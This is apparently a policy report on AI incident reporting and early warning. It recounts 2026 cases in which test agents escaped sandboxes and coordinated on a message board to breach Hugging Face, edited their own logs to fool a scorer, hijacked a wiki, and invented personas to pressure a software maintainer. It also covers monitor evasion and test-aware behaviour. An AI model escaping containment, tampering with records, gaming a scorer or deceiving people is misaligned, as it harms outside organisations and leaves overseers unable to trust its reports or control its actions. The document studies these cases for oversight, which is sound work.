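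The NRC can score a stuck valve because engineers know the main ways a reactor core can melt. Nobody has a comparable list for an AI agent that gains access to a system it shouldn't have, let alone a probability for each further step towards serious harm. Bommasani and colleagues note that even AI model evaluation lacks a rigorous science, and Wei and Heim describe AI incident analysis as immature. Analysts could still use the NRC's basic approach without the probabilities, by recording which safeguards failed in an event, which remained, and whether anything but luck prevented serious harm.

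Designs in the older industries also change slowly. The approach to Dulles was the same in December 1974 as in October, so United's experience applied exactly to TWA. AI developers replace their models every few months and often change them in between. Even in aviation, experience can stop applying when a design changes. Boeing added new software to a decades-old design for the 737 MAX, and pilots' long experience of earlier 737s did not prepare them for it.

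The CDC could calculate that 15 cases were expected because it knew both the number of doses and the normal rate of the illness. An AI developer can count how often people use its model, but using an agent to summarise a document is hardly comparable to using one to control a company's servers. Many harms also have no normal rate to compare against. If a chatbot made its users slightly more likely to fall for fraud, the evidence would resemble that on Vioxx, a small rise in something already common.

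Finally, the older reporting systems mostly deal with people who want to avoid accidents, as the staff at Davis-Besse did when the valve stuck. Someone using a model to do harm won't report it.

One advantage AI has over these fields is that its systems can leave detailed logs. The Lion Air captain's report left out the most important fact, but a log of an AI agent's actions would usually contain the key facts about an incident. Once one customer reports a fault, the developer can also search other customers' logs for the same pattern, whereas United's report did not allow investigators to find every other aircraft that had descended too early on the way to Dulles.

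The second advantage is speed. When a model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can correct or suspend it for every customer at once. This could matter a great deal when serious harm is close. In the simple rate model, if reporting catches an average of two precursors a year and serious harm occurs an average of once a year, cutting the time to a remedy from six months to one week raises the chance of acting before the harm from 40 to 65 per cent.

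Neither advantage applies to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Their developers can't recall other people's copies or see the logs from them. Even with a hosted model, the developer's logs could show that a command deleted some files without showing that they were a hospital's only backup. Wei and Heim compare the problem to pesticide poisoning, for which American authorities draw on farm workers, doctors, poison control centres, laboratories and state governments.

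Somebody also has to read the logs, just as somebody had to read the FAA's records of 80 close calls. And being able to switch a system off everywhere helps only if somebody is willing to do it on incomplete evidence, before the permanent fix is ready. The FAA could have grounded the 737 MAX in the United States on any of the 132 days between the two crashes.

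## How soon were the agent incidents of 2026 noticed and reported?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI had not told the agents to attack a real company and had meant to keep them off the internet. Its staff had seen signs of trouble since May. In the three months after the break-in, developers and outside researchers disclosed a series of other incidents. Some of these disclosures included enough dates to show how long it took anyone to notice the incident and how much longer it took to tell the people affected.

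### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI trains and tests its agents in sandboxes, computing environments cut off from other systems. The agents could get software from an internal service, but OpenAI did not intend them to communicate with one another, and it restricted or blocked their access to the internet.

According to the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August, an agent received a spreadsheet task on 8 May that was unintentionally impossible because it depended on files the agent could not reach. The agent kept working, tried and failed to get online, and left a file on the internal service along the way. Four days later, another agent left a note there asking for a missing file. More agents found notes like this and added their own, and the notes grew into a message board. By 26 May, agents were reaching the internet, partly by using information from the board. Around that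 time, a team at OpenAI noticed an agent using the board and agents going online without permission.

On 26 June, agents taking the hacking test gained administrator control of the internal service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced the activity to the test and saw the message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop. The agents carried on until they overloaded the service late on 4 July, and responders did not discover how much control the agents had until then. OpenAI took the service offline, closed the weaknesses it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. By the end of 8 July, agents had found another way onto the internet and started a new message board.

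The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. Agents ran their own code on 41 of the company's servers, took passwords and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that the company detected the intrusion "earlier this week" through its own monitoring, removed the attacker and informed the police. The company could tell that the attacker was an autonomous system of AI agents, but it did not know which model the agents ran on or who had built them.

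OpenAI also did not know that it was responsible. On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about agents attacking OpenAI's own systems, which was separate from the activity that led to Hugging Face. While cleaning up, responders found Hugging Face passwords among the agents' stored files, and on 20 July they asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its attacker had stolen them. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this was how OpenAI found out that it was responsible. OpenAI publicly disclosed the breach on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

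OpenAI's discovery delay, counted from the start of the attack, was therefore nine days, and its notification delay was less than one day. The notification delay was excellent, but discovery within nine days depended on an alert about something else and on a victim that had investigated the attack well enough to recognise the stolen passwords.

OpenAI later let in three outside investigators but limited what they could examine. Two came from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the new message board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Many had impossible tasks and were trying to fool the test's automated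 scorer. They had already worked out how to produce the right answers, but they believed the scorer would check how they had got them. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the scorer worked.

The investigators also found that at least 20 per cent of the agents they studied showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions. About 7 per cent of the records contained small falsifications. The agents' written reasoning suggested that they wanted to deceive the scorer rather than people, but the falsifications would also have misled anyone who later relied on the records. Such logs are one of the few advantages AI has over older industries in incident reporting, and they are less useful if agents can edit them.

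### What the May signals could have told someone

OpenAI blames the breach on an unusual combination of impossible tasks, models that persist for a long time, and messages from other agents that drew them away from their goal. All three were present by mid-May. The May events therefore shared causes with the later attack, which makes them precursors in the strict sense. According to the records, on 26 May agents also created a repository on the site of Hugging Face, the eventual victim, using login details that its users had accidentally exposed on the web. OpenAI has found no evidence that this activity was connected to the July attack.

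Someone who put the May events together could have learned that agents with impossible tasks would look for a way out of the sandbox, that the sandbox did not hold them, and that one agent's discovery could help all the others. The last point was the most important. Developers were used to models that cheat, and a single agent asking for a missing file would have looked like a minor example of a familiar problem. Arnold and Llerena (2026) recall in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that METR had reported a few months earlier that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests. Even with the May events put together, nobody could have predicted the date or scale of the breach.

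OpenAI had plenty of time to act before the attack. It began on 11 July, 46 days after agents first reached the internet on 26 May, 14 days after the alert of 27 June and six days after responders discovered that the agents controlled the internal service. Only on 19 July did OpenAI treat an alert as serious, and its responders then began stopping the tests within six hours.

A response in May could also have affected how OpenAI trained the model that did most of the damage. According to Willison's timeline, compiled from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, training of this "highly persistent" model began on 11 June, more than two weeks after the first internet access. The model could read the messages that earlier agents had left. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI also found a training run in which agents increasingly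 learned to probe and exploit their surroundings when their tools did not work, and some were rewarded for it. The delay may therefore have made the agents more dangerous as well as leaving them free to act.

People noticed the events but did not recognise what they meant. OpenAI says that in early July the significance of the message board was "not apparent" to the leaders responsible for incident response. The team that had seen the board in May and the staff who saw it in June evidently had not conveyed its significance to them.

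On 6 July, a day after responders to the outage discovered that the agents controlled the internal service, OpenAI reported the software flaw behind it to the software's maker. Software companies have an established routine for such reports, but OpenAI had none for telling anyone that its agents were cooperating to escape their restrictions. So it fixed the flaw and restarted the tests with the agents' behaviour unchanged, the kind of repair the *Columbia* investigators had criticised. OpenAI has since argued that the whole industry lacks a standard for disclosing such behaviour.

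A report might also have helped other companies. Hugging Face could have searched its site for exposed login details, and might have found the 14 that agents discovered in a public dataset on 10 July. Other developers could have checked their own tests for similar break-ins. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into an outside system during a test in January, and Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test in May. As with United's near miss before the TWA crash, nobody outside the company concerned was warned.

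### Five slower cases

The Hugging Face breach became known within days because the victim was a sophisticated technology company that was monitoring its servers. Most of the other incidents of 2026 took months to become known.

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent got into a web portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The portal held aggregate figures on health spending and drug subsidies, and the Australian government said the agent had not accessed any personal information. OpenAI discovered the access in August and told the government on 10 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made it public two weeks later and complained that OpenAI had taken too long, according to the Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026).

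Exactly a month after the Medicare event, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had asked the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to detectives. Anthropic discovered the false tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October.

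Another Anthropic model, which the company was testing, submitted one visa application in May and 19 in August through a public form on the US State Department's website. According to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026), Anthropic told the department on 8 October. Officials had not processed any of the applications.

On 28 September, Transluce, an outside AI research lab, told the Canadian government it had found signs that agents had tried to hack the website of Library and Archives Canada on 28 May and 9 June. The attempts were crude and apparently failed. Transluce thought they resembled activity it had linked to OpenAI's agents, but it could not confidently attribute them. OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings.

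The German case was the largest. Starting in May, agents made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a little-used German website about programming that anyone could edit. They turned it into a message board for sharing ways to cheat on OpenAI's tests and hide what they were doing. The site's moderator began deleting the pages in June, and the agents made backup copies. A group of independent researchers called Nightingale found the activity in late August while searching the web for unauthorised agents. Seetharaman and Satter (2026) reported the findings on 4 September in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*.

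OpenAI confirmed the incident only after that report and did not say when it had learned of it. Two people familiar with the matter told Seetharaman and Satter that OpenAI had known for weeks. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that the researchers found the agents' activity stopped abruptly after visitors with links to OpenAI came to the site. This supports what the two people said. The European Commission has confirmed that OpenAI sent it a report about the wiki, but not when the report arrived.

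The table below separates the two delays wherever the dates allow. Discovery here is always the developer's, even if someone else noticed first.

| Event | Discovery | Notification | Discovery delay | Notification delay | Total | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach, from 11 July | 20 July | 20 July | 9 days | Under 1 day | 9 days | Hugging Face, by 16 July |
| Australian Medicare portal, 18 June | August | 10 September | 44–74 days | 10–40 days | 84 days | OpenAI |
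| False tip in Philadelphia, 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 72 days | 9 days | 81 days | Anthropic |
| US visa applications, May and August | No date given | 8 October | Unknown | Unknown | 130–160 days for May, 38–68 for August | Anthropic |
| Library and Archives Canada, 28 May and 9 June | Developer unconfirmed | 28 September, by Transluce | Unknown | Unknown | 123 and 111 days | Transluce |
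| German wiki, from May | No date given | Public on 4 September | Unknown | Unknown | 96–126 days to publication | The site's moderator in June, then Nightingale in August |

In all three cases where the two delays can be separated, discovery took longer than notification. Discovery took 72 of the 81 days in Philadelphia (89 per cent) and between 52 and 88 per cent of the delay for the Medicare portal, depending on when in August OpenAI found out. Albanese's complaint was fair, because OpenAI waited at least ten days, and perhaps as many as 40, before telling his government. But even if OpenAI had told it immediately, Australia would have learned of the event at least 44 days after it happened. In the German case, if OpenAI knew for weeks and told nobody until a journalist asked, a larger share of the delay was its own choice.

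None of these five events is known to have caused serious harm, so nobody can say whether the warnings would have been early enough. News of the Medicare event took 84 days to reach the Australian government. As a rough comparison, if news of the events of 26 May in the Hugging Face case had taken as long to reach someone who would act on it, it would have arrived on 18 August, more than a month after the attack.

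Three separable cases are too few to establish a typical delay, and the table leaves out every incident that nobody has found. The known delays also depend heavily on when companies started looking. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's disclosure in July led Anthropic to search 141,006 records of its own hacking tests, where it found three break-ins. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that this search missed a batch of records containing the January break-in, which Anthropic found only when it looked further. By then, the company had held the evidence for more than six months. A developer that checked its records every week could have found the break-in within days.

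More incidents became public in the autumn. On 18 September, Google confirmed its three break-ins from May after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*. On 23 October, Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos 5 model had created fake identities during a test that summer to pressure a real person into accepting harmful software. More cases from the same months may well emerge, so the average delay for incidents in 2026 is likely to rise.

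### Incidents that never involved a customer

Several of these events came from internal use, meaning a developer's own use or testing of its models. The Hugging Face breach happened during an internal test, and OpenAI never meant to release the main model involved. The agents on the German wiki were exchanging tips about OpenAI's tests. Anthropic was testing the model that applied for visas, and also appears to have run the exercise that produced the false police tip. A reporting system covering only released products would have missed all of them.

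A reporting system that covered only unreleased models would also miss some incidents. One of the two models that attacked Hugging Face was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public, although the version in the test had fewer safeguards. Claude Haiku 4.5 was also a released model. Whether an incident deserves a report should depend more on what the agents did to outsiders than on whether the model was on sale.

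Arnold and Llerena expect developers' internal use of their own models to become more important. They argue that developers are likely to be the first and most sophisticated users of these models, which will usually be more capable than anything the public can use. Developers may also run them with fewer safeguards, especially when testing the limits of what a model can do. If so, the most dangerous behaviour may first appear where the fewest outsiders can see it. California already had a reporting law in force, but a state official said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the threshold for a mandatory report, according to Mission Local.

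Internal use also removes many of the people who would normally notice. Customers can complain when a product fails, but when an agent gets out of a test, the only witnesses are the developer's staff and whoever the agent happens to affect. Those outsiders may see nothing unusual. For the moderator of the German wiki, the incident meant deleting unwanted pages, and for the Philadelphia website it was a piece of spam. Hugging Face did recognise that its attacker was an AI, but could not tell whose agents were responsible. It shut down the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own models, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

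Researchers who look across many websites have a better chance of noticing agents. Nightingale's researchers recognised the agents on the wiki by the speed of their edits and their intense focus on the kind of technical questions developers use in tests. About half the accounts also had names that suggested a link with OpenAI. Within days, the group had found agents on 12 more websites, according to Fortune (2026). This method works only for agents that leave public traces. It would not have found the intrusion at Hugging Face, and it will become less useful if agents stop using names that point to their developer.

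### Misaligned agents or a poor sandbox?

Experts disagree about what the Hugging Face breach showed. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, objects to describing the agents as "rogue". In comments quoted by Common Dreams, she argued that people were confusing autonomy with a faulty reward function, the rule that scores a system's behaviour in training. The AI, she said, was doing a task "it was directed and given access to do". She added that few people understand the limits of sandboxes. Some security specialists thought the main lessons were old ones. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends isolating anything that runs code and closely monitoring passwords and machine accounts.

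A good deal of evidence supports this view. OpenAI had told the agents to hack, removed some of their safeguards and given many of them tasks they could not complete. It had also given many agents the same login for the internal service. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, an article on the technical report, OpenAI found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and controls of the public ChatGPT. However, OpenAI was testing its own models, and a hundredfold reduction may not be enough, since it would still leave seven of the 700 attackers if applied evenly.

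Others see the breach as a sign of misalignment. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Institute stressed that nobody had used the AI to do harm and that "the AI itself was the attacker". One of the three outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot. OpenAI accepts part of this criticism in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which describes the models' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks.

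Poor containment alone does not easily explain the investigators' findings. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents had realised the attack was outside their task and unethical, and had joined in because they thought it would help other agents. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the message board at the height of the attack quickly took part. Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, which would be odd if they were pursuing only the highest score. This may have an ordinary explanation, since OpenAI had trained the main model to collaborate with other agents.

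The smaller incidents also suggest that the hacking test was not the only cause. The trouble in May began with a spreadsheet. The model that sent the false murder tip did not have to escape from anything, because it was supposed to be using websites and the form was open to everyone. Anthropic found it "very difficult" to turn Mythos 5 away from its attack, even when it told the model that it was on the wrong path and dealing with real people. Anthropic says its newer models are less likely to behave this way.

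The two views overlap, because a faulty reward is one of the standard explanations for how a developer ends up with a misaligned agent. Khlaaf is right that the breach is not evidence that the agents had ambitions of their own, since everything the investigators describe them doing was aimed at passing a test. But the weak sandbox explains only how the agents could reach Hugging Face, not why hundreds of them attacked a company whose only connection to their task was that it might hold useful information.

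The disagreement matters for early warning because it affects which remedy people choose after a report. If poor containment was the whole problem, a better sandbox should solve it. OpenAI tried a limited version of that remedy on 5 and 6 July, and agents were back on the internet on 8 July. Someone who shares Khlaaf's view could reply that the repair was inadequate, and outsiders would need more detail to judge. Arnold and Llerena list some open questions, which they credit to the researcher Stephen Casper: how hard the sandbox was to escape, what instructions and incentives the agents had, and how the models differed from those on sale. Without the answers, readers of an incident report could not tell whether customers' agents were likely to do the same thing.

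## Which signals would warn that AI agents are becoming dangerous?

One report of an agent breaking a rule is weak evidence that agents are becoming more dangerous. The agent may have misunderstood its task, or the developer may have set an impossible one. A series of reports can be much better evidence, provided somebody grades each incident's severity and works out how often such incidents happen.

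### Overreach and deception

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* catalogues cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. METR grades each case on overreach, which is how far beyond its task the agent knowingly went, and on deception, which is what it did to avoid notice or hide its actions. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) gives breaking out of a sandbox as an example of overreach and lying to users as an example of deception. If the hospital agent deleted a folder that staff had told it to leave alone, that would be overreach, and telling them afterwards that the folder had always been empty would be deception. An agent that honestly mistook the backup for waste would not belong in the catalogue, however much damage it did, because METR is looking for agents that knew they were overstepping.

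Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. In the lowest tier, the agent stays within the bounds of its task. In higher tiers, it gets past routine security or monitoring, and in the highest it resists people actively investigating it or trying to shut it down. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, places each incident within its tier. It scores overreach by how hard the same action would have been for a person, and deception by how hard it would be to discover reliably. Seven of the incidents come from Anthropic's report on Opus 4.7 itself. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises a related concern about Anthropic's own tests, that models from one family may agree because they share assumptions.

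As of June 2026, the catalogue held 44 incidents, and 25 of them involved both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 if someone had applied it.

That conclusion is less reassuring than it sounds, because the catalogue includes only incidents that somebody found. An incident would be missing if the agent had erased the evidence well. METR accepts that there may have been much more severe incidents that companies did not catch or disclose.

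The catalogue is also far from a random sample. METR took 18 of the cases from its own tests, choosing the most interesting of more than 100 instances of cheating. Another 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, the documents that developers publish about a model's abilities and risks. Three come from an OpenAI blog post, and companies shared the last two anonymously. Anthropic's large share may only reflect how much it publishes. The catalogue is useful for judging how serious the known cases are, but nobody can use it to calculate a rate or compare companies.

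The Hugging Face investigation in August found agents moving towards a kind of deception missing from the catalogue. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the agents' records, but these were trials that a reader would easily notice. Agents also changed some logs they could reach, but the investigators did not see them alter the original source of the records. So the agents had not hidden what they did, and routine monitoring could still have caught them. But they had worked together on how to hide it and made some progress, which nobody would have expected from the 44 earlier cases.

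### How often agents overstep

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has published one of the few incident reports that include the number of runs. Its *Incident Report* describes a hacking challenge for agents on a simulated network, which AISI ran 122 times with seven models. AISI gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking to measure the most the models could do. In 10 of the runs, agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, all between 25 and 28 July 2026.

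In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm. Most of the 19 actions were part of this one sustained effort, so they are not 19 separate incidents.

Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two, both in a single run. Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs were bad, compared with one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. If the two models were equally likely to misbehave, chance would produce a result this favourable to GPT-5.6 Sol only about 2 per cent of the time. However, that calculation treats the runs as independent, and they were not, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

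Other published rates come from very different settings. The Free Press Journal reports that, according to Anthropic's system card, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape a sandbox in 1.5 per cent of test runs. Anthropic stressed that these were adversarial tests in which the model could not complete the task any other way. When Anthropic monitored use of the earlier Claude Opus 5 inside the company, it caught the model trying to get round safeguards or network restrictions at a rate below 0.01 per cent.

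*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* graded 8,600 records of coding agents in real use, some from a public collection called SWE-chat and some from the researchers' own agents. In 1.9 per cent of the SWE-chat sessions, it found a severe case of an agent weakening monitoring or review without the user's permission.

| What the agents did | Setting | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 acted against real people or organisations online | Hacking test, safeguards off | 9 of 43 runs (21%) | AISI |
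| GPT-5.6 Sol did the same | Same test | 1 of 35 runs (3%) | AISI |
| Coding agents severely weakened monitoring or review | Real coding sessions | 1.9% | *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* |
| Opus 5.5 tried to escape a sandbox | Tests with no permitted way to finish | 1.5% | The Free Press Journal |
| Opus 5 tried to get round restrictions | Anthropic's internal use | Under 0.01% | Anthropic |

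The highest rate, for Mythos 5, is more than 2,000 times the lowest, for Opus 5. These rates can't be used to compare how dangerous the two models are, because the tests measured different acts and some gave the agents a strong reason to misbehave. A rise in the rate is a warning only if the test and its conditions stay the same.

Developers have good reasons to keep changing their tests, though. Anthropic says in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) that it widened its alignment tests to include longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents. The new tests are probably better, but nobody can compare their results directly with older figures. The simplest solution is to run the previous model on the new tests as well.

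### Why a count misleads without the number of runs

Suppose a developer runs a sandbox test 10,000 times in spring and records 150 escape attempts. In autumn, it runs the same test 100,000 times on a new model and records 600:

spring: 150/10,000 = 1.5 per cent

autumn: 600/100,000 = 0.6 per cent

The number of attempts has quadrupled, but the new model is less than half as likely to make one. Counts can also understate the risk. If the developer had run the autumn test only 2,000 times and recorded 60 attempts, the count would have fallen by more than half while the rate doubled to 3 per cent.

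The number of attempts still matters, because each one could go badly wrong. If one attempt in 1,000 caused serious harm, 600 attempts would be four times as dangerous as 150, even if the 600 came from the better model. A regulator therefore needs the rate to judge the model and the count to judge the exposure.

The total used to calculate an incident rate also has to cover the right runs. InfoQ's *Anthropic's Claude Breaches Sandbox During Model Security Evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic's first search of its hacking tests found three incidents in 141,006 runs, or about one in 47,000. After finding a fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million records of many kinds. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), an automatic scan picked out 9.2 million records that showed signs of internet access, and Claude's review of those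 found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. Four in 481 million is about one in 120 million, a rate more than 2,500 times lower than the first.

Between the two searches, Anthropic had added millions of records from agents that showed no sign of having been online and so had little chance of attacking anyone. The models themselves had not become any safer. The best total would include only runs in which the agent could have carried out the behavior being measured. AISI's 122 runs meet that standard because every agent had internet access.

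Test runs are so few that they can miss misbehaviour. The other five models in AISI's test took no unauthorised action online in their 44 runs. But if those models misbehaved in 7 per cent of runs on average, there would still be about a one in 25 chance of seeing no incidents in 44 runs. Small changes in the rate are even harder to detect. A developer would need about 1,500 runs of each model to have an 80 per cent chance of confirming, by the usual statistical standard, that the rate had doubled from 1.5 to 3 per cent.

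### Five signals, from weakest to strongest

Unauthorised action is the most common signal and the easiest to explain away. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'* describes how an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally disabled the target of its hacking exercise in January. It tried to quit eight times, failed, and then broke into an outside organisation's computer, which it apparently took for part of the exercise. Anthropic was less concerned about this case than about the other three cases.

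Impossible tasks and unclear limits can explain much of the unauthorised action by AI agents. In AISI's tests, some misconfigured prompts led agents to believe wrongly that they could not succeed within the rules, and AISI had not told them to leave outsiders alone. But agents also overstepped in some runs where they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly. A rising rate of unauthorised action on tasks that agents can finish within the rules would therefore be a warning. So would acts that become more serious while the rate stays steady, such as attacks on outside companies when earlier agents had only read files they shouldn't have.

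Persistence after correction is stronger evidence, because someone has told the agent that it is doing wrong. When a member of the public challenged the harmful code in AISI's test, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. That person was not in charge of the agent, so this was not quite disobedience. The Meta director's agent came closer to disobedience when it reportedly kept trying to delete her emails after she told it to stop, although that case was less serious.

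An agent that keeps working after an order to stop may never have received the order, or may have lost track of it during a long task. The agent's records can often show whether this happened. If its written reasoning mentions the order and it continues anyway, it neither missed the order nor forgot it. A rise in the share of agents that do this would be a warning, and even one agent resisting a shutdown would be serious.

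Acquiring access or resources means taking things such as passwords, computing power or control of a machine. In a hacking test, the tester may have asked for this. It is more worrying when an agent takes access that its task doesn't require, or keeps it after the task is over. METR's main concern is a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. After studying four leading companies in February and March 2026, METR concluded that their agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small one, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one running against a determined effort to stop it. METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. Even one such case in ordinary use would be a warning.

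The amount of computing an agent uses is a poor signal, and an unfamiliar user or purpose is a better one. METR (2026) describes how a human attacker stole its login details for an AI service and used about $600,000 in credits over three weeks. METR didn't notice because its own experiments used so much computing that heavy use looked normal.

When agents coordinate, one agent's discovery can become a problem with all of them. But coordination is innocent when a developer has designed agents to work together, and training for teamwork may lead them to cooperate where nobody intended it, so agents asking each other for help is a fairly weak warning sign. It is a stronger sign when agents organise prohibited work, as they did before the attack on Hugging Face. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments, about 10 per cent of all assignments on the message board while that agent was active. Wijk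 and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that originated with it.

AISI saw a smaller version of this when one agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge. To measure coordination, a tester could place such a message where agents will find it and record how many respond. A higher response rate in a newer model would be a warning, especially if agents joined in work that didn't help with their own tasks.

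Concealment is the strongest signal because it makes the other four harder to see. But a false statement may be an honest mistake. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe cases of agents overselling their work, such as by declaring an unfinished task done, in 1.8 per cent of SWE-chat sessions, and some of those agents may have been mistaken. Falsifying a record by accident is much harder. A higher rate of misleading statements would justify looking more closely, but a single successful change to a developer's original logs would be reason to stop, since nobody could then trust any of the other rates.

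The competing explanation for the Hugging Face falsifications is that the agents meant them for the automated scorer rather than for people. The agent in AISI's test did deceive real people, though it may not have believed they were real. AISI has found mixed evidence about what the agent believed and is still investigating.

An event can be harmful even if the agent's motives were innocent, since, as Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* points out, agents need no agenda of their own to cause damage. The explanation still matters because it points to a remedy, and researchers can often test it. If they suspect that an impossible task or a vague instruction was to blame, they can run the test again with a task that the agent can finish or an explicit instruction. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants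 investigators to also ask whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour.

At least one developer has already changed its assessment because of such signals. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the estimated risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing the recent incidents in hacking tests. Three weeks later, Claude Opus 5.5 had the best scores yet on Anthropic's main alignment test, but its *System Card* (2026) left the risk at "low". That was sensible, because good results on simulated tasks are weaker evidence than attacks on real companies. METR (2026) doesn't provide outside confirmation of the good scores, because its pre-release evaluation of Opus 5.5 examined the model's effect on AI research, not its alignment.

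### What monitoring misses

All of these signals depend on somebody noticing what agents do. AISI stopped its test within an hour of an alert, but the behaviour had started three days earlier. The alert came from general security monitoring, which picked up unusual traffic leaving the institute's systems. AISI had no real-time monitoring of the test itself and has since decided to build it. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not reconsider this quickly enough as models improved.

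Monitors built to catch misbehaving AI can fail too. METR reports that one of its researchers, working inside Anthropic and playing the part of a misbehaving AI, disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. If the monitors had also been able to read the researcher's notes, they would have caught the attempt almost immediately. METR concluded that current models would find the monitors very hard to beat, because the models have to write out their plans for difficult tasks, and a monitor can read those plans.

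This protection depends on the written reasoning being complete and readable. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects that monitors miss any reasoning a model doesn't write down. METR's argument partly answers this, since a long and complicated plan is hard to carry out without writing it down, but a short deception may not need much planning. If a new model's reasoning is harder to follow, its developer is less able to detect concealment, even if the number of recorded incidents stays the same or falls. The developer should therefore report the loss of readability as a warning too.

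Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. Tests will understate how often an agent breaks rules if it is more careful when it thinks someone is watching, and overstate it if the agent breaks rules because it thinks the situation isn't real. The Opus 4.6 break-in suggests that the second problem occurs in practice, but nobody knows which is larger. Developers can check by comparing test results with records of ordinary use, as long as they count the same acts in both.

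People can fill some of the gaps. Sidhu and colleagues cite a finding that people reported 38.3 per cent of incidents in generative AI cloud services. They also point out that some harms are spread so thinly that no developer could detect them, and the only evidence comes from the people affected. Those people may send a bug report to the company whose product they use, or go to the police or a journalist. In AISI's test, one person refused the harmful code, and another opened a suspicious file only inside a secure, isolated environment. Neither needed to know that an AI agent was responsible to protect themselves, and someone who doesn't know that has no reason to tell the developer.

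## Can reporting catch an attempt to build a biological weapon?

The agents in the 2026 incidents worked on other people's computers, so they left traces that somebody could eventually find. A person trying to make a biological weapon leaves far fewer traces. They may ask an AI model some questions, but they do the physical work in a laboratory or a spare room. Any warning has to come from scraps of evidence that several people hold, most of whom have no duty to tell anyone.

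### What the models can do for a novice

Developers began to treat this danger as a practical one in 2025. *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a set of notes on the International AI Safety Report, records that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices create biological weapons. OpenAI classes such models as "High" capability and has applied that label to its leading models since July 2025 as a precaution, without claiming proof. Anthropic uses two levels, CB-1 for help with known chemical and biological weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones that could do far more damage. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, although it thought the model could significantly help well-resourced groups if run without safeguards.

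Many of the tests behind such judgements measure knowledge. OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94 per cent of experts on a written test of troubleshooting virology procedures. That doesn't show whether a beginner with a chatbot could carry out the procedures in a lab.

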